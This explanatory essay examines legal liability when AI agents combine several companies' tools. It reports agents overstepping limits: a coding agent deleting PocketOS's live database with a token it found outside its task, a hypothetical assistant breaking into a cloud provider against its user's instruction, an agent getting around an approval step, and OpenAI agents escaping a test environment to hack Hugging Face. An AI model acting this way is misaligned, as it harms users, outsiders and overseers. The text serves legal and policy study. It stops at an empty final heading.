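# Who is accountable when an AI agent causes harm by combining several companies' services

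## How one agent comes to depend on many companies, and why blame is hard to place

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and uses other software to reach a goal its user has set. An agent can book a flight as well as suggest one, as a chatbot might, by searching an airline's system, reading the user's calendar and charging a card. Different companies usually run these services. Many have no contract with one another, and each handles only its part of the task.

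When such a task ends in a loss, the law has to decide who owed the victim a duty of care, who pays compensation, and who ultimately bears the cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether existing liability rules can do this for AI in general. Harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and several parties share responsibility. An agent adds another party for each company whose service it calls during the task.

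### How an agent calls a tool

The model in an agent mostly takes in and produces text. To do more, it needs tools, which are services the agent can call to search mail, store files or send money. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). MCP standardises how a service describes its tools and how an agent lists and calls them. A company that writes one MCP server (the program that offers its tools) can therefore serve any agent that supports the protocol, including agents from companies it has never dealt with.

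Under the specification of the Model Context Protocol, a call runs roughly like this:

1. The agent's software asks each connected server for its tools. Every tool comes with a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a list of the inputs it accepts.
2. The model reads the descriptions together with the user's request and picks a tool.
3. The agent's software sends a request with the tool's name and the inputs filled in. Where the service requires it, a credential goes along to show what the caller may do.
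4. The server does the work and returns a result or an error. It can also ask for something first, such as a confirmation from the user.
5. The model reads the result and chooses the next step, which may be a call to another company's tool.

Because the model picks its tools while the task is running, nobody can be sure in advance which companies a request will involve. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) made the same point about AI services before the Model Context Protocol (MCP) existed. They noted that a chain of services may differ each time it runs, and that it may only become clear which services were involved after the chain has produced its outcome. The number of possible chains has since grown greatly. MCP's maintainers (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main developer kits in July 2026, though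 downloads are a poor proxy for users because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) covered 177,000 MCP tools, and its data included nearly 17,000 servers from GitHub, the code-sharing site.

A handoff is the point at which data, instructions or authority pass from one company's service to another's. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), handoffs run through the host, the application that runs the agent. One of MCP's design principles is that the full conversation history stays with the host, and a server should not be able to read all of it or see into other servers. This is a sensible security rule, since a mail company has no need to read bank details. But it also means the mail company cannot tell that a message it delivered is about to trigger a payment.

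### The invoice example

Suppose Dana, a consumer, asks her AI agent to pay her builder $50,000. The agent calls a mail tool, which returns an invoice from her inbox. The invoice is a forgery with the builder's name and altered bank details. Next the agent calls a company-registry tool, which confirms that the builder exists. Finally it calls a payment tool with the account number from the invoice, and the money goes to a fraudster.

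Each tool worked as documented. The mail tool found a message that matched the search, the registry tool confirmed that the builder's company was on the register, and the payment tool paid the account given in a properly authorised request. None of the three providers had promised to check that the account belonged to the builder, and they have no contracts with one another. The assistant treated the company's registration as evidence that the invoice was genuine. Dana asked for the payment but did not choose the account. In this example, the fraudster has vanished and the builder still wants his money.

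Apart from the agent, Dana's case is ordinary. ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026) describes an Australian construction firm that paid an AU$900,000 invoice in 2024. Criminals had broken into the supplier's system and changed the account details, and the email came from the supplier's genuine address. The firm's bank recovered most of the money. One accounts team had received, judged and paid the invoice, so it was clear who was responsible for the mistaken judgement. Dana's assistant, however, drew on services from three companies for the same judgement, and a fourth company's model may have made it.

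### Who does what, and what each can see

In 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than 20 members of the country's legal community to work out how private law applies to agents. The resulting discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), sorts the parties by what each controls. The table adapts that scheme to Dana's payment.

| Role | In the invoice example | Controls | Usually cannot see or control |
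|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer: trains the AI model inside the agent | The company whose model read the invoice and picked the tools | Training, safety tests, general guardrails | How others use the model and which tools they connect to it |
| System provider: assembles model, instructions and tools into an agent and offers it to users | The company behind the assistant | Choice of tools, instructions, approval steps, access limits | How the model came to behave as it does; the inside of other companies' tools |
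| Tool provider: runs a service that an agent can call | The mail, registry and payment companies | The tool's code, security and access rules | Why an agent calls the tool and what it does with the result |
| Deployer: an organisation that uses an agent in its own business | Nobody, since Dana is a consumer | Permissions, choice of tasks, staff oversight | Design flaws and outages further up the chain |
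| User | Dana | The request, and any approvals the assistant asks for | The same flaws and outages, with fewer means of finding out |
| Outsider: affected without having taken part | The builder | Next to nothing | The whole chain |

One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a model developer that sells its own assistant is also the system provider. IMDA's annex has a longer list of nine kinds of actor, with separate entries for companies that supply agent-building platforms and for those that supply or operate the software that coordinates an agent's steps.

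Different parties hold the knowledge and the control along this chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' failure modes but not the eventual uses, while users know the use but may not know the failure modes. They conclude that no single party has a complete picture of the system. That conclusion needs qualifying for Dana's payment, because the host held the invoice, the registry's answer and the payment request together. The system provider could have compared them if the assistant ran on its computers, but if it ran on Dana's laptop, perhaps only Dana could have.

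### Three ways for a task to go wrong

Sometimes one service is defective. If the payment tool had swapped two digits of a correct account number, the payment company would be at fault, and the other companies would bear little blame.

A service can also cause harm while working properly if the wrong person uses it. If a thief steals Dana's credential and uses the payment tool to empty her account, the thief is the wrongdoer. The remaining dispute is over who should have guarded the credential or detected the intruder.

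Blame is hard to place when every service works as documented and the harm comes from combining them. The invoice example mostly fits this description, although a fraudster did misuse email to plant the forged invoice. He would have to repay Dana if anyone could find him. None of the companies' services malfunctioned.

More testing of each part would not necessarily have helped. Cobbe and colleagues warn that statistical guarantees for separate components may fail once the components are combined, and Reed and colleagues note that risks from interactions may stay hidden until the system is in use. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) extends the point to agents, where harm can result from a long series of steps and third-party add-ons that no single party designed or controlled from end to end.

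*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the coordinating agent as responsible for accepting or rejecting whatever its model and tools return, even when a tool returns something false. On that view, the assistant should have refused the invoice, and the mail and registry companies are not to blame. This seems right about where the mistake happened. But an agent is software with no money and no legal personality, so the responsibility has to pass to somebody behind it. That might be the system provider, or it might be Dana, if the assistant's terms of use make her answerable for everything it does.

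The MCP specification is not much help in choosing between them. It requires a server to validate its inputs, control access and sanitize its outputs. It only recommends the checks that could have caught a bad combination. The agent's software "should" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and "should" validate a tool's results before the model reads them. Even a requirement in a technical standard does not create a legal duty, though a court might look to the standard when it decides what reasonable care involves.

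### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see along such a chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with. Beyond that, it may not know which other companies are involved or what they do with the data. The registry company can see only as far as the assistant that sent the query. The payment company sees an amount, an account and a valid credential, but not the invoice.

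The problem also arises inside the agent. *Position is Power* (2025) applies the idea to system prompts, the standing instructions that companies place before a user's request. Each organisation sees only the instructions it added, so when the model misbehaves, the organisation cannot tell whether the cause is its own text, somebody else's or the combination.

Before the event, no company could assess the risk of a chain it could not see. Afterwards, the victim has to reconstruct that chain from outside, with less information than any of the companies had. Public records help only a little. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to find links among about 9,700 organisations, but acknowledges that private deals are missing. Even a complete map of this kind would show only who supplies whom in general. Identifying which services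 one assistant called for one payment requires a log of the individual handoffs.

Companies can also use the limits of what they can see in the supply chain to their advantage. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes every boundary between organisations as an opportunity to deflect blame to somebody else in the network. Cobbe and her co-authors go further and argue that large providers arrange their supply chains to keep control while avoiding legal responsibility, for example through terms of service that disclaim liability for whatever happens downstream. If they are right, a company that says it could not see a problem should also be asked whether it could have looked.

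### What a negligence claim has to show

Dana's simplest claims are under contract, against companies whose terms she accepted, but those terms may well exclude the loss. A contract ordinarily binds only the people who made it, so she cannot enforce a promise that one company in the chain made to another. Where she has no contract with a company, the usual claim is in negligence, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's reading of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 2026 statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The taskforce coordinates statements on how existing English law applies to new technology. These statements are not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted earlier ones.

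A party is negligent if it owes someone a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care, and harms them as a result. IMDA sets out these elements for Singapore and regards them as broadly the same across common-law countries.

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm that person or a class of people that includes them. In Singapore this depends on whether harm was foreseeable, how close the relationship was, and whether policy reasons speak against a duty. The registry company has probably never heard of Dana.
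- **Breach.** The defendant did less than a reasonable company in its position would have done. Working as documented does not settle this, because a company writes its own documentation and may have promised too little.
- **Causation.** The breach led to the loss. Without the forged invoice there would have been no payment to the fraudster, but the assistant might have paid without asking the registry at all. Running the task again proves little, since the model may choose differently the second time.
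- **Recoverable loss.** Dana can prove the amount, and it is of a kind the defendant could have foreseen. The exact route to the loss need not have been foreseeable. A payment company can certainly foresee that money may go astray, whereas for a registry the point is arguable.

She has to prove all four against each company she sues. If she succeeds against several companies whose failures together caused the loss, joint and several liability may let her collect the whole sum from any of them. She may equally fail against all of them. Most of IMDA's group thought the common law could deal with many agent cases, and the taskforce is similarly confident about English law. But the Singapore group also expected serious practical problems with proof, and it left open who should bear a loss that occurs even though everyone took reasonable care.

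Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable however careful it was. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that American courts usually apply this rule to defective products, but when a service causes harm, they usually ask whether the provider took reasonable care. Software has traits of both products and services. Even under strict liability, Dana would need to point to a defect, and there is no obvious one in three tools that worked as documented.

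A regulator's fine is different again. A public authority can impose one for breaking a rule even if nobody has lost money, and the proceeds normally go to the state. The payment company could pay a heavy fine over this transfer and Dana would still be $50,000 short.

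## The PocketOS deletion: one agent, four companies and their contracts

The invoice example is invented, but a real case involved a similar spread of companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that sells car-rental firms software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS had given the agent its task. Anysphere supplied the agent, a coding tool then called Cursor and now called Grok Build. Anthropic had trained the model inside it, Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway, a cloud hosting company, stored the database.

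### The deletion and the recovery

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account on X the next day. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this order of events:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it met a credential that did not match.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, which is roughly a disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
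3. To do so it needed an API token, a string of characters that serves as a password for programs. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It sent Railway one request containing the token and the volume's ID. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live data, and the backups that PocketOS could reach went with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. The list is weak evidence of the cause, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards, based on the conversation. The deletion request is better evidence, and Crane and Railway have both published the same one.

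PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the weekend helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* both report a 30-hour outage. The figure probably comes from Crane's post, which says Railway had gone 30 hours without telling him whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS was running again on the old backup, so the service may have been down for less than 30 hours.

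Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the data on Sunday evening from a separate set of disaster backups in under an hour, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. The article is probably wrong to report that a three-month gap remained in the data. Railway says the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery, which mentions no gap.

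### Two accounts of one token

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says nothing warned him it could also delete storage. He describes every Railway token as a master key that customers cannot limit by operation, environment or resource.

Railway disputes part of this. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes four levels of access:

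- An account token opens everything in the customer's account.
- A workspace token opens a single workspace.
- A project token opens a single project, and the customer can narrow it further to one environment, such as staging.
- OAuth, a system for connecting outside apps, lets the user grant an app specific permissions.

PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required.

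Crane therefore seems to have been wrong that tokens can't be limited by environment, but he may have been right that they can't be limited by operation. Abdelwahab describes three token types but mentions no way for a customer to allow changes to domains while forbidding the deletion of storage. A token limited to staging would have stopped this agent. But if PocketOS needed to manage its live domains, even a project token might have been able to delete the live database.

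Crane complained that Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data, so one deletion removed both. Abdelwahab replied that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies elsewhere. Crane could not see those copies, and he says that for more than a day Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

Both sides agree that Railway's API, the channel that programs use, deleted volumes immediately. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying it, so the customer could undo the deletion. Railway extended this delay to the API within days and announced the change in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). In an American federal court, PocketOS generally could not use that change to prove negligence, because the rules of evidence exclude later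 fixes for that purpose. The older dashboard delay would be more useful to PocketOS, because it suggests that Railway already knew customers delete volumes by mistake.

### What each company controlled

Many people online blamed Crane, and Baba Aissa (2026) used that view as a headline, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"). Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production code. By Crane's account, nobody made that decision, because the agent found the token itself, though PocketOS had left it accessible. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* questions whether all Railway tokens have such broad permissions.

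Crane accepted some of the criticism. In PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), he says PocketOS's mistake was keeping a production key on its computer. He also compares the vendors' safeguards to airbags that a driver paid for but that turn out not to exist. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time Railway recovered the data.

| Company and role | What it controlled | What it could have done differently | What it said |
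|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, deployer | The task, its own computers and keys, its outside backups | Kept the token away from the agent; kept a recent backup outside Railway | Admitted the stray key; mainly blamed Cursor and Railway |
| Anysphere, system provider | The agent's standing instructions, approval prompts and blocks on commands | Held any request to delete storage until a person approved it | No known statement |
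| Anthropic, model developer | The model's training | Trained the model to stop and ask before using a credential that nobody had given it | No known statement |
| Railway, tool provider | Token types, the API, the deletion delay, backups | Applied the 48-hour delay to the API; labelled the powers of each token | Conceded that the token choice was unclear; recovered the data; changed the API |

Most of these steps would probably have prevented the loss or kept it small. But a company that omitted one did not necessarily fail to take reasonable care, and whether it did may depend on its role.

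This case is a less clear example than Dana's because the agent broke its instructions. Railway's system worked as designed with a valid token, and Crane himself quotes the line in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. But he also quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that can stop commands from destroying a production environment, and says a Cursor team member acknowledged a serious bug in a related safeguard in December 2025. If he is right on both points, Anysphere would struggle to argue that the failure was unforeseeable.

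### What the contracts leave of a $200,000 loss

Three kinds of clause determine most of what a customer can recover. A disclaimer withdraws promises about quality, typically by supplying the service "as is". A cap limits what one side will pay. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's costs if an outsider brings a claim.

Such clauses are common. ConductAtlas monitors 352 platforms, and its *Limitation of Liability Cap* counts 285 whose terms include caps or similar limits.

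Nobody has published a figure for PocketOS's loss. Suppose that Railway had never recovered the data, that PocketOS had paid 20 rental firms $8,000 each in compensation, and that rebuilding the records had cost it another $40,000. The total is $200,000. Suppose also that PocketOS paid Cursor $200 a month and Railway $500, and that it had its own contract with Anthropic at $300 a month. The caps would then work out as follows:

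| Agreement | Cap | Most PocketOS could recover | Where it would have to bring the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, standard terms | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $1,200 | Courts in two Texas counties |
| Cursor, business agreement | 12 months' fees | $2,400 | Courts in the same two counties |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | 12 months' fees | $3,600 | Arbitration in San Francisco |
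| Railway, enterprise agreement | 12 months' fees | $6,000 | Courts in San Francisco |

These caps come from Anysphere's *Terms of Service* and *Master Services Agreement*, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026). Only one of the two Anysphere agreements would apply, so PocketOS could recover at most $12,000, or 6% of its loss. For Railway's cap alone to cover the $200,000 loss, PocketOS would have had to pay Railway nearly $16,700 a month.

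Crane does not say which plan PocketOS had with either Cursor or Railway. Railway's *Terms of Service* cover its smaller customers, and they also cap damages but require disputes to go to arbitration. Both Cursor documents are versions from after the incident, so the caps in April may have been different.

Read literally, the contracts could reduce even the $12,000 to nearly nothing, because they also exclude certain kinds of loss. Railway's enterprise agreement, Anthropic's terms and Cursor's business agreement all rule out compensation for lost data. Cursor's standard terms rule out compensation for indirect loss, and they make users responsible for data loss if they have switched on automatic code execution. Crane does not say in his post whether he had switched it on, but nothing in the post suggests that a person approved the deletion. Railway also makes its enterprise customers responsible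 for their own backups.

PocketOS could still avoid Railway's liability limits, including the one on lost data, by proving gross negligence, which usually means an extreme departure from ordinary care. It could point out that Railway had put a delay on its dashboard but not on its API. Railway would answer that automated deployment systems relied on immediate execution, that narrower tokens existed, and that it kept disaster copies. Gross negligence looks hard to prove on those facts. Cursor's business agreement has a narrower exception, under which gross negligence removes the liability cap but not the exclusion of lost data.

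That agreement also contains a warranty that the service will perform substantially as its documentation describes. If the guardrails Crane quotes were part of that documentation, PocketOS could argue breach of contract. The warranty would help establish fault, but the exclusion of lost data would still be an obstacle to compensation.

Anthropic's position depends on whether it had a contract with PocketOS. PocketOS used Claude through Cursor, and Crane mentions no separate agreement. Without one, PocketOS has no contract claim against Anthropic and could not recover the $3,600. But Anthropic's liability cap would not apply either, because PocketOS would never have accepted it. Cursor's business agreement disclaims warranties on behalf of the companies that supply its AI models, but it does not extend its cap to them, and it gives no rights to outsiders other than Anysphere's affiliates.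 PocketOS would be left with a negligence claim against Anthropic. It might recover more that way, but it is much less certain that Anthropic owed a duty of care to a company it had never dealt with.

PocketOS would also find it difficult to sue all three companies together. It might have to sue Anysphere in a Texas court and Railway in a San Francisco court, and take its claim against Anthropic to arbitration. The defendant in each case could blame a company that wasn't a party to it, and no single tribunal would necessarily hear all the evidence.

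Anysphere has changed its terms on where users can bring claims against it since the deletion. ConductAtlas' *Mandatory Arbitration and Class Action Waiver* records that, six days after the deletion, Cursor's terms required individual arbitration or small claims court unless the user had opted out within 30 days of accepting them. On 13 August, Anysphere changed the terms to send disputes to the Texas courts, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026). The new clause also covers earlier conduct, but PocketOS could dispute whether a change made in August can govern an event in April.

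### The car-rental firms

The rental firms subscribed to PocketOS, and that was their only contract in this chain. Crane says they had no idea such a failure was possible. Under privity, the rule that kept Dana from enforcing other companies' promises, a rental firm cannot sue Railway for breaking a promise to PocketOS, even if the breach emptied the firm's booking system. American courts make an exception where the parties intended an outsider to have enforceable rights, and England has had a similar exception by statute since 1999. Cursor's business agreement limits such rights to Anysphere's own affiliates, which excludes the rental firms.

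In the example, each firm would claim its $8,000 from PocketOS, subject to any cap in PocketOS's own terms. PocketOS could not pass the claims on through the suppliers' indemnities, because in the three business agreements the suppliers promise to defend the customer only against intellectual property claims. Even that protection has exceptions for infringement caused by combining the service with other companies' technology.

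Privity also helps the firms, because they never accepted Railway's cap. It would therefore not limit a negligence claim against Railway if a court found that Railway owed them a duty of care. PocketOS might still end up paying. Under the enterprise agreement, a customer must indemnify Railway against outsiders' claims that result from the customer's negligence, and the cap does not apply to that obligation. If a rental firm won $8,000 from Railway, and PocketOS had been negligent in leaving the token on its computer, Railway could ask PocketOS for the full $8,000. If all 20 firms won that amount, the total would be $160,000, while Railway's ordinary liability to PocketOS would be capped at $6,000.

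Dana would do no better under such terms. If her assistant cost $20 a month and came with Cursor's standard cap, she could recover at most $120 of her $50,000, unless consumer law overrode the cap. Her builder has no contract with any of the companies and could not make even that limited contract claim.

Crane wrote on 25 April that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. Two days later he was offering to work with Railway on its tools. Neither Tom's Hardware nor PC Gamer reports that PocketOS or a rental firm filed a claim. If none did and insurance didn't pay, PocketOS and its customers bore the cost of the lost weekend. Anysphere's current terms give PocketOS until April 2027 to bring federal claims against Anysphere and until April 2028 to bring state-law claims.

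## Singapore's test case and the lawsuit that followed the same pattern

PocketOS had accepted the terms of the company that deleted its data, but the victims in a hypothetical case from the May 2026 discussion paper by IMDA's working group have no contract with any company behind the agent. In that case, the agent goes far outside its task and breaks into another company's servers. Two months after the paper was published, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had gone far outside their task and broken into a real company's servers.

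### Alice's assistant and cloud provider Z

Alice uses a personal assistant from Company Y that can operate a web browser much as a person would. She gives it a link to a document, stored by cloud provider Z, that contains her name, phone number and card details. With every new task, she tells the assistant to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact, such as buying something or opening private data she has not already authorised.

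She asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, as its service agreement allows. The agent breaks into Z's servers to get the document, even though Z has taken industry-standard security measures. The break-in causes Z financial losses and further downtime. It also makes other people's documents public, and some of those people later lose money to identity thieves.

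The agent's written reasoning shows that it classified the break-in as a high-impact step, which it would normally have consulted Alice about. But it expected her to be asleep and the class to fill up.

The group also heard about a real case that makes this more plausible. A coding agent had fixed a bug and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval step and released the fix.

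### What each party could have done

The group started from what each party controlled and then considered what reasonable care might have required of it.

| Party | What it controlled | What reasonable care could have required | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, guardrails | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclose remaining weaknesses, such as how often it asks for confirmation | It cannot anticipate every use |
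| Tool provider | The browser tool's code, access controls and rate limits | Perhaps block some actions; disclose the limits of its safeguards | The tool did not malfunction |
| Company Y, system provider | The agent's instructions, choice of tools and approval steps | Test whether the agent obeys instructions and avoids illegal acts; build in human oversight; disclose risks | Good tests may still miss rare behaviour |
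| Alice, user | Her request, instructions and approvals | Tell the agent to ask first; perhaps monitor it | Constant monitoring would be a heavy burden |
| Z, cloud provider | Its own security | Standard security; perhaps measures against agents, such as CAPTCHA tests | It may not have expected agents at all |
| People whose data leaked | Where they stored their documents | Nothing | None: they are only claimants |

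Alice seems to have met the standard the group proposed for her, that of a "reasonable non-technical user", because she had already given the instruction that such a user might be expected to give. Company Y's conduct is harder to defend. Alice's instruction was only text that the model could override, whereas Y could have built an approval step into the software around the model. Y's terms warned her that the agent might act unexpectedly and made her responsible for whatever it did, but a warning protects users less well than a working approval step.

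Members disagreed about how much the model developer should be responsible for. Some expected it to deal only with general risks. Others thought that because it controls the model's basic behaviour, it had a duty to do more, and to tell the companies further down the chain what could still go wrong.

If Z's security had been poor, a court could reduce its compensation for contributory negligence, and the people whose data leaked might sue Z as well.

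### Should the browser tool have blocked the break-in?

The tool provider is the hardest party to judge. Alice's tool is software that controls a browser. The model chooses an action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen, and the tool carries it out. The tool did this correctly, and no unauthorised person used it. The group's remaining question was whether the provider should have added safeguards against what the agent was doing. The answer matters to Dana, whose three tools also worked as documented.

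The group thought this might depend on how the agent got in. If it went through a website already known to be harmful, the tool provider could have put that site on a blocklist. Similarly, a rate limit could stop an agent from guessing thousands of passwords on one login page. But an agent that exploits an unknown flaw may send Z only a few requests that look like ordinary browsing, and the provider would have to understand Z's system better than Z did to recognise them as an attack.

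Where the tool runs also matters. IMDA gives Browserbase and Playwright as examples of browser tools. Browserbase runs browsers on its own computers for customers, so it can look for suspicious patterns during a task. Playwright is free software that developers can download and run themselves, so its makers do not see the clicks, and a developer who disliked a built-in block could remove it.

Blocking could also stop legitimate work, because security companies probe their clients' systems with permission and their clicks may look the same as an attacker's. A provider that inspected every page would see a great deal of private information, including Alice's card details.

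A sensible duty would therefore be narrow. A provider that hosts the tool should stop harmful uses it can easily recognise, and should tell Company Y what it does not check. If the agent used an unknown flaw, the browser provider would probably not be liable. Dana's payment company might be more likely to be held liable if it could easily have compared the builder's name with the name on the account.

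### Why the victims could still lose

Even if one of these companies was careless, Z and the people whose data leaked would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care. Singapore's courts decide this with the Spandeck test, named after a 2007 case. The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the companies could foreseeably harm outsiders. Proximity, the closeness of the relationship, was the harder part of the test. If Company Y owed a duty to everyone its agent might reach on the internet, it would owe one to practically the whole world.

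Some members saw a way round this, because companies release agents for large-scale use and people already expect those companies to fix security flaws after release. A company with more control over an agent is also arguably closer to the agent's potential victims. These arguments seem stronger for a duty to Z than for a duty to Z's other customers, because Y could predict that its assistant would log in to cloud storage but knew nothing about whose documents were stored next to Alice's. American courts have found duties to strangers in some data-breach cases, though those cases concern companies that held or handled the data.

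The next obstacle is remoteness, the rule that limits a negligent party's liability to foreseeable types of harm. The harm need not happen in a foreseeable way. In the leading British case on this point, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns were an obvious risk of leaving the lamps there, so the boy won.

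The group gives the example of a company that uses an agent to trade. The company may not foresee that the agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent will lose somebody's money. On this view, a loss can be foreseeable even when the agent causes it in an unexpected way.

Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. If the type of harm is "exposure of personal data", it is a foreseeable risk of an assistant that handles personal data. If it is "damage from a criminal break-in", Company Y can reply that nobody expects a break-in from software that books classes. The group thought the break-in was arguably an abnormal and disproportionate escalation. Some members answered that everyone knows agents do unexpected things. Others wanted a more definite type of harm than "something unforeseen". Their objection is reasonable, because otherwise foreseeability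 would hardly limit liability.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations using agents cannot rely on the agents' unpredictability as an excuse, because published incidents have put them on notice that agents exceed their instructions. Courts judge foreseeability at the time of the carelessness, so this argument gets stronger with each incident that companies disclose.

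Alice's assistant wrote its reasoning before it acted, whereas PocketOS's agent wrote its "confession" after the deletion, so the assistant's reasoning is better evidence. It is still not a record of what happened inside the model, because a model generates this text in the same way as its other output, and the text may leave out what actually drove the decision. If a court accepted the reasoning, Alice would benefit most, because the agent had registered her instruction and overrode it, so a better-worded instruction would probably have made no difference. At a US Senate hearing in September, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research recommended preserving agents' reasoning, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Without a rule requiring this, a victim would depend on Company Y having kept the reasoning.

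Dana would find it easier to bring a claim against the company behind her assistant, because she is its customer and paying the wrong account is an obvious risk of software that makes payments. Her builder, like Z, is an outsider.

### Strict liability and the options in between

If everyone in Alice's case had taken reasonable care, negligence law would leave the loss with Z and the people whose data leaked. The group also considered strict liability, under which Z and those people could claim from any of several defined parties, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer. The companies would then divide the liability among themselves.

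Supporters said this would spare victims a long technical dispute they are badly placed to win and give companies a reason to limit what their agents can do. Some members compared a misbehaving agent to the water in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a 19th-century case in which a reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. Under the rule from that case, a landowner who brings something dangerous onto his land can be liable if it escapes, even if he was careful. Other members hesitated to call an agent a dangerous thing.

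Opponents worried that companies might stay out of the market because an agent can cause far more kinds of harm than a reservoir. They also thought that users would become less careful, and that a company with thorough safety tests would pay the same as one with none. But if the tests work, the careful company will have fewer accidents to pay for, and it can ask for a smaller share when the companies divide the bill. Those savings would still be little help to a small company facing one enormous claim.

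The group listed several compromises with very different effects. Suppose the break-in cost Z $400,000 and 50 people each lost $4,000 to identity thieves, for a combined loss of $600,000.

| Rule | Z receives | The 50 people receive |
|---|---|---|
| Full strict liability | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Total capped at $300,000, shared in proportion | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Only victims one step from the agent can claim | $400,000 | Nothing |
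| Only high-risk uses count | Nothing, if booking a class is low-risk | Nothing |
| Only agents sold to consumers count | $400,000 | $200,000 |

The group did not define a hop when it spoke of "one-hop" and "two-hop" distance limits, but on a natural reading Z is one hop from the agent and the people with documents on its servers are two. A one-hop limit would therefore exclude the victims who had the least control. The restriction to consumer products would help Alice's victims but not PocketOS, because a business was using the agent in that case.

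Another suggestion was for one company to pay the victims first and then recover shares from the others. The group would choose that company by its closeness to the case or its ability to pay. These criteria may lead to different choices, because Y dealt with Alice but the model developer may be much richer. The group also discussed keeping negligence as the standard but shifting the burden of proof, so that a company would have to show it had been careful.

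### The break-ins of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had traded over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack.

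The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). They also got into a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, but not into its core platform (OECD, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*, 2026). In September, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they had reached at least a dozen more sites.

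Other developers had incidents like OpenAI's. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Anthropic's Claude models had breached three companies' systems since April, and that a Meta model had hacked another company during a security test. In its own September assessment, Anthropic counted four incidents. Its models had been told they were working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

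These disclosures undercut the argument that a break-in is too strange to foresee, especially for a developer that tests hacking skills with the usual safeguards removed. A company like Y, which sells a booking assistant with safeguards in place, could still argue that its product is different. The incidents also strengthen the criticism of OpenAI's test set-up. In a joint letter of 4 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026), state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated.

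### The suits against OpenAI

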